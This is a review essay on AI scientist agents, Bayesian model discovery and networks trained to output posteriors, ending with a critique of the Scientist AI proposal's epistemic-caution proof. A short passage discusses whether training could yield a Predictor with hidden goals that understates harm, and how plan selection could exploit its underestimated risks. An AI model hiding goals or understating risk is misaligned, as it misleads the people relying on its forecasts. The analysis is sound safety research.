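Agents in DiscoverPhysics failed most often because they never considered the right kind of law. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in an invented world with 36 objects spread over five areas. The agent first learns a theory in which every object works independently at its own rate, and this theory is exactly right for the practice cases.

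In the rest of the world, several objects can belong to one hidden individual that acts only once per time step, so they have to take turns. In each area, the resulting silences have a plausible alternative explanation, such as a shared power supply. An agent has to combine evidence from different areas to see that the silences have a common cause. After up to 200 actions, it must predict three instrument readings that follow an intervention it has never seen.

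Eleven models each used the same simple program. When they had to find the replacement theory themselves, the models rejected the original theory in 46% of their runs on average and never proposed the hidden individuals. When the researchers described the hidden law without giving its details, the models ran about three times as many experiments (14.8 per run instead of 5.0) but established only about one more of the 18 findings available in the world.

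Two newer systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, established 7.6 and 7.1 findings per run, compared with 3.5 for the eleven models on the same versions of the world. Each newer system ran in its developer's own agent software. In five of its eight runs without the description of the law, Claude Fable 5.1 also redefined the variables as the hidden law requires. In one of those five, it predicted two of the three readings exactly and missed the third by one.

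No system predicted all three within 200 actions, although a scripted solution needs only 39. With 600 actions, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded once, when it had both the description of the law and records that lined up evidence from different areas.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that gathering the evidence is at least as much of an obstacle as turning it into a new way of describing the world, which is where they locate the difficulty. The agent had all the evidence for at least one of the three main changes to the theory in only 11 of 512 runs, and it stated the change in six of those. The test consists of a single invented world, and no people have attempted it for comparison.

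### ARIA's five worlds

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tracked successive models on its own test. Its *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes a sharp rise in ability over the six months to June 2026, with uneven results across subjects. ARIA gives the full account in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026).

ARIA built an agent called Albert, which has separate roles for exploring, proposing hypotheses, deciding what to test, carrying out experiments, and summarising the records when they become too long. Albert can run for up to 24 hours in each of five virtual worlds, which represent chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules that do not hold on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't enter the training data of future models.

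In chemistry, Albert found all five rules with GPT-5.5 but only two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, it found every relationship with Gemini 3.5 Flash and all but one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of ecology, genetics and physics. Overall, Albert found at most about 70% of the rules with GPT-5.5.

ARIA's scoring is lenient in that it takes the best of three runs in each world and does not penalise wrong rules, so an agent can gain by listing many guesses. It is stricter about partly correct rules, which earn no credit. The score doesn't measure how well a submitted theory would predict new experiments.

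The sharp rise is still plausible, because DiscoverPhysics also reports one. On a single attempt, GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of the DiscoverPhysics worlds and GPT-5.5 passed 22%.

### Adding hypotheses when the old ones fail

In most of these tests, the language model both proposes and judges the hypotheses. To help it, Yu and colleagues built a system that records every hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and its probability. The agent must review the whole record before it finishes. The system reduced prediction errors on DiscoverPhysics by up to 94% compared with the best alternative they tested, although the language model still estimates the probabilities itself.

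Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a language model to propose mechanisms and a Bayesian calculation to evaluate them. The system recalculates the probabilities of theories after each experiment, whereas the proposed Scientist AI would train a network to output those probabilities directly.

The system keeps a pool of candidate models, each with a structure m and adjustable constants θ. For all the data D collected so far, it estimates the evidence for each candidate:

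p(D | m) = ∫ p(D | θ, m) p(θ | m) dθ

A candidate law's marginal likelihood is the probability it assigns to the data, averaged over the prior for its constants. The marginal likelihood and the law's own prior probability together determine its posterior probability.

Averaging over the values a law's constants could take penalises unnecessary flexibility. Suppose one law has no adjustable constants and gives the data a probability of 0.1. A more flexible law gives them a probability of 0.2 for a tenth of the values its constant could take, and almost zero for the rest. Its average probability, or evidence, is about 0.02, so the data favour the simpler law by 5 to 1 even though the flexible one can fit better.

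The system next chooses the experiment on which its candidates disagree most, using disagreement to approximate expected information gain. It then checks how well the best candidate predicted the result, and can also check the fit to all earlier data. If the error is too large, it shows the language model the data and asks for new candidates, often variations on the old ones. It then calculates their evidence and drops the least probable candidates.

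The system can add new rules to its hypothesis space after a poor prediction, which addresses the problem of a missing rule. Murphy reports that it needed fewer experiments than several alternatives on problems about chemical reactions, blood glucose and a simulated nerve cell. He scores how well it predicts new experiments, not whether it recovers the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can lead to similar predictions.

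One of his chemical examples shows how the method can still settle on a wrong law. The true reaction rate was kECᵅ, where E is the amount of enzyme, C is the concentration of the substance it acts on, and k and α are constants. After 15 experiments, the system's best formula was

rate = kECⁿ / (Kⁿ + Cⁿ)

When C is much smaller than K, the denominator hardly changes, and the formula behaves like the true law. As C grows, the predicted rate levels off while the true rate keeps rising. The formula's error was more than twice the passing threshold. *LLM-AutoSciLab*'s own method, which fitted a simple product of powers, passed on this example but failed badly on a more complicated reaction where Murphy's system passed.

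The check for missing rules also depends on which experiments the system chooses. Suppose a reaction speeds up with temperature, but none of the candidate hypotheses includes temperature. A system that looks for experiments on which the candidates disagree then has no reason to vary it, just as a learner without the exception rule expected to learn nothing from asking about 32. While the temperature stays the same, the predictions can remain accurate, and the system never asks for a new hypothesis.

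## Can a network trained to output a Bayesian posterior be trusted where it has no data?

Murphy's system calculates its posterior anew after every experiment, whereas amortised inference trains a network to output one directly. The network's answers can be wrong for two reasons. The exact posterior may be wrong about the world, and the network may be wrong about the posterior. The two errors add up:

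truth − network's answer = (truth − exact answer) + (exact answer − network's answer)

For example, the exact learner that fitted a straight line to a parabola predicted 2.83 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. If a network trained to imitate this learner predicted 4, it would overshoot the learner's prediction by 1.17, but its error would be 5 instead of 6.17. That improvement would be luck, because a poor imitation can also land further from the true value.

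*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortised inference, contrasts such networks with older sampling methods. A converged sampler returns the posterior for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. When real data differ from the simulations used to train a network, its answer can deviate from that posterior and be biased towards its training data and inductive bias.

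*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second error. Its model assumes that each value in a series is fresh noise plus θ times the previous noise, with θ between −1 and 1. The data came instead from a process with changing volatility, and varied far less than any θ allows. Successive values were uncorrelated, so the sensible estimate was θ = 0. A network that output the posterior directly did well. Another network learnt the likelihood, and the posterior calculated from it piled up at the edge of the allowed range. Both methods are meant to approximate the same posterior, so at least one of them missed it badly. Kelly and colleagues consider it hard to predict how either method will behave when the simulator is wrong.

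### When the universe differs from the simulation

Cosmologists train networks on simulated universes to estimate how much matter the real one contains and how strongly that matter clumps. One source of evidence is weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the matter in front of them. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this problem, which supplied 25,856 simulated maps covering 101 combinations of the two quantities. Entrants had to give each estimate with a one-standard-deviation range, which should contain the true value about 68% of the time. The leading entries' ranges contained it between 64.5% and 72.3% of the time, even on maps from ten new combinations.

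This is good evidence that networks can interpolate between simulations, but the same simulator produced the training and test maps. One team also used 100,000 simulations that took less computation and only roughly resembled the official ones. With these alone, its validation score stayed below −20, compared with 11.66 for its best network on the official simulations (higher is better).

Established simulators also disagree enough to bias a network's estimates. *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-body Simulations* (2025) describes a network trained on simulations from a gravity code called Gadget. On simulations from Ramses, another gravity code, the network's estimates of the matter density were always too high. On the IllustrisTNG simulations, which also include gas, it often got the density right, but its estimates of the clumping were always biased.

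Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, trained a network on IllustrisTNG galaxies and applied it to simulations that model exploding stars and black holes differently. The network failed to recover either of the quantities it was trained to infer and gave overconfident posteriors, mainly for simulations with more galaxies than any in training. For simulations within the training range, its error on the matter density was only 1.5 times the usual size. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from unfamiliar inputs, but without the exact posterior, we can't tell how much came from the network and how much from the simulator.

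Held-out simulations can't reveal either problem, as Kelly and colleagues point out, because they come from the same simulator as the training data.

### Spotting a mismatch

Some checks can be done without knowing the correct answers, because they only compare real data with simulated data. BayesFlow's tools reduce each dataset to a few summary numbers and flag real data whose summaries are unusual compared with those of the simulated data. Posterior predictive checks run the simulator with the inferred parameter values and compare the results with the observations.

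The lensing competition has a second phase that tests such detectors. Entrants must identify maps made under different physical assumptions without having seen any examples. The score is the average share of these maps detected at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 5%. In their earlier description of the challenge, Dai and colleagues give results for three simple methods:

| Method | Score for estimating the two quantities | Altered maps detected |
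|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum (clumping at each scale) | 4.58 | 21% |
| Neural network's estimates | 8.68 | 11% |
| Network trained to compress and reconstruct maps | – | 13% |
| Random guessing | – | 1.3% |

The neural network was much better than the power spectrum at estimation but only half as good at detection. A likely reason is that the network reduces each map to two numbers. The test then fits a pair of cosmological quantities to those two numbers, and the fit is nearly always good, so there is little misfit to detect. The power spectrum keeps more numbers, and altered physics can produce a pattern in them that no pair of quantities explains. Competitors may well have built better detectors than these baselines.

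Other methods try to correct the mismatch by learning a model of the simulator's errors. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) notes that a single observation provides only weak information about those errors, so its method learns from many real observations together.

### Networks trained on invented tables

Prior-fitted networks train on many kinds of synthetic problems, not just the one kind a scientific simulator describes, so a single network can make predictions from almost any table of data. The best-known one, TabPFN, trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets generated by random causal models, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). The user supplies a table with known answers as the prompt, and the network approximates the posterior predictive distribution for new rows without changing its weights.

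A real table may be unlike all the synthetic tables the network was trained on. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which applies TabPFN to scientific simulators, warns that TabPFN's behaviour depends on how well its training prior matches the simulator. The rows to be predicted may also be unlike the labelled rows in the same table. Training does little to prepare the network for this mismatch, because both sets of rows come from the same source in every synthetic table.

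According to *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026), the forecast with the lowest training loss uses the new row's inputs, as well as the labelled rows, as evidence about the rule. Researchers usually assume that only the labelled rows count, which makes it easy to misidentify the posterior that the network is trained to output. Suppose that half of the synthetic training tables have inputs from 0 to 1 and follow straight lines, while the rest have inputs from 0 to 10 and follow curves. A new row at 8 must then belong to a curve, even if all the labelled rows lie between 0 and 1 and fit a line. The best forecast far from the labelled data therefore depends on how the designers happened to pair inputs with rules.

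In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN and a similar network, TabICL, on 14 datasets in which the new rows differed from the labelled ones. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points on seven of them, including drops of 15.6 points for heart disease and 83.5 for types of forest cover, and improved on two others.

They also built a detector, CALD, that needs no labels for the new rows. It briefly retrains the network's final layers to stay accurate on some familiar labelled rows while contradicting the network's earlier predictions on the new ones. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict. If they differ enough, the network can achieve both, and its error on the familiar rows ends up lower. CALD therefore flags the new rows when this error is unusually low.

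The better of CALD's TabPFN and TabICL versions detected at least 99% of the altered batches for six of the seven harmful changes, and 71% for the seventh, heart disease. But CALD also raised an alarm at least 98% of the time on a bank marketing dataset, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, and at least 92% of the time on hospital readmissions, where accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The researchers chose the settings for these results using known altered data, which a user would not have, although a fixed setting performed similarly on average.

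Nguyen and colleagues prove that no detector of this kind can track harm perfectly. Suppose a network makes mistakes only on patients over 80. An influx of thirty-year-olds changes the data a great deal without causing more mistakes, whereas a small rise in the number of patients over 80 causes more. A detector that sees only the inputs has no information about which patients the network gets wrong.

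Changing the training prior has not solved the problem either. Drift-Resilient TabPFN trains on synthetic tables whose causal models change over time, but it lowered accuracy on the altered rows of the 14 datasets by an average of 1.4 points.

### What the Scientist AI would learn

The Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero, extends amortised inference to almost anything language can describe. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and outputs Q(y | x), the probability that y is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

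Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the target of training as the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is a fixed set of n observations and P₀ is a prior over causal models, programs that describe how some facts bring about others. The prior is meant to be broad, for example by favouring models with short descriptions. The data record most text only as the fact that somebody made a claim, so the Predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. The training objective must reach its minimum only when Q equals Pₙ on every query, and it must not reward the Predictor for how its answers affect the world.

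Training a GFlowNet is one way to approximate a posterior over explanations. The network builds explanations piece by piece, and training adjusts it until it produces each complete explanation with probability proportional to that explanation's prior times its likelihood. Nobody has to list the explanations in advance, but the network can give far too little probability to a good one that it never builds during training.

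Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor with hidden goals, because such a Predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that this argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. Only the Predictor's accuracy can protect against those.

### The proof of epistemic caution

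A central part of the accuracy argument is "epistemic caution", which means that the Predictor is not confident where the posterior is not. For a small number ρ, a query counts as a failure if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 and Pₙ < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 and Pₙ > ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of queries in use on which it fails falls to zero as training continues.

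The proof has three steps:

1. On every failure, Q and Pₙ differ by more than ρ/2.
2. By assumption, the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use. That is, there is a tolerance δ that shrinks to zero during training, and the share of these queries on which Q and Pₙ differ by more than δ also falls to zero.
3. Once δ is below ρ/2, every failure is one of the queries in step 2, so the share of failures falls to zero too.

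The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption in step 2, that the network stays close to the posterior on the queries people actually send. A sceptic would question that assumption. The transformers of Hill and colleagues predicted well on familiar prompts but failed on inputs in new directions, where exact inference would have succeeded.

Caution is also defined relative to the posterior, not the world, so a Predictor that reproduced the straight-line learner's misplaced certainty at x = 3 would count as perfectly cautious. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient, the prior is bad or the model is misspecified.

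### One query in a million

Bengio and colleagues add that, after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when new experiments test it under conditions where it hadn't been tested before.

Suppose that one query in a million concerns such a regime and that the Predictor's overall failure rate is also one in a million. It could then fail on every query about the regime and on no others. More generally, if the regime makes up a share r of all queries and the overall failure rate is ε, the failure rate inside the regime can be as high as ε/r:

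| Overall failure rate | Possible failure rate in the regime | Random test queries needed to confirm the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million |

The last column assumes that testers find no failures and want 95% confidence. They would also need the exact posterior probability for every test query, which is usually impossible to compute. If they knew where the regime was, about 300 queries from inside it would be enough to confirm a failure rate below 1% there.

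Queries about situations where the network has no data may not stay rare. Researchers using the system to make discoveries will often ask about untested regimes. An AI agent that generates thousands of plans and keeps those the Predictor rates as safe will also tend to select plans whose risk the Predictor underestimates. The definition of caution covers any query the system receives, but the convergence assumption must also hold for these harder queries. Adversarial queries are outside the paper's scope.

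### Would abstention or a safety margin help?

Bengio and colleagues recommend that, in safety-critical uses, the software around the Predictor withhold answers when uncertainty is large. This should prevent many errors, but not failures of caution, which by definition occur when the Predictor's uncertainty is low. A guardrail also withholds answers likely to cause harm, but its risk estimates come from a Predictor too. Catching a confident error requires a separate signal, such as a detector for unfamiliar data, and the lensing and table results show how unreliable such signals can be.

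Bengio and colleagues also propose a safety margin. If Q is within δ of the posterior on all but a small share β of queries, a user who needs the posterior to lie between l and h can require Q to lie between l + δ and h − δ. For example, if the posterior risk must be below 10% and δ is 4 percentage points, the user accepts only estimates below 6%.

The margin works for ordinary approximation errors if δ is known, but the paper leaves measuring this computational uncertainty to future work. The one-in-a-million regime can also fall entirely within the share β that the margin does not cover. If the posterior risk there is 60% and the Predictor outputs 1%, the margin would have to be 59 points to cover the error, and no estimate could then satisfy the 10% limit. Even a margin that wide would not protect against errors in the posterior itself.

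### Would shared mechanisms or a complete model class help?

The proposal also addresses the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so that what the Predictor learns from past events constrains its forecasts. LawZero also expects the learned mechanisms to generalise to new situations, as scientific theories do.

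This helps with extrapolation because it rules out laws that change for no reason after training. But an untested regime can involve new conditions even when the law is unchanged. The parabola and the curve that straightens after x = 1 could each be a fixed mechanism that holds before and after training, and both fit measurements between 0 and 1 equally well. If the program for the straightening curve is 20 bits longer, a prior that halves with each extra bit makes the parabola about a million times more probable. The posterior then puts nearly all its probability on y = 9 at x = 3. If the real curve straightens, both the posterior and a Predictor that matches it perfectly are wrong.

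The paper also assumes that the model class contains at least one correct causal model, and gives every model in the class a prior above zero. Since the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, this is much more plausible than assuming that the truth is a straight line. Under this assumption, enough of the right evidence could eventually reveal the true law. The paper separately requires the data to become fully informative as their number grows without limit, but at any given time there may be no data from the untested regime.

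Having the correct model in the class also helps little if the Predictor leaves it out of its average. Nobody can average over every possible explanation, so a trained component called the Explainer proposes a small set of relevant statements, and the Predictor averages over those. The Explainer could miss the right explanation, as the agents in DiscoverPhysics often did.
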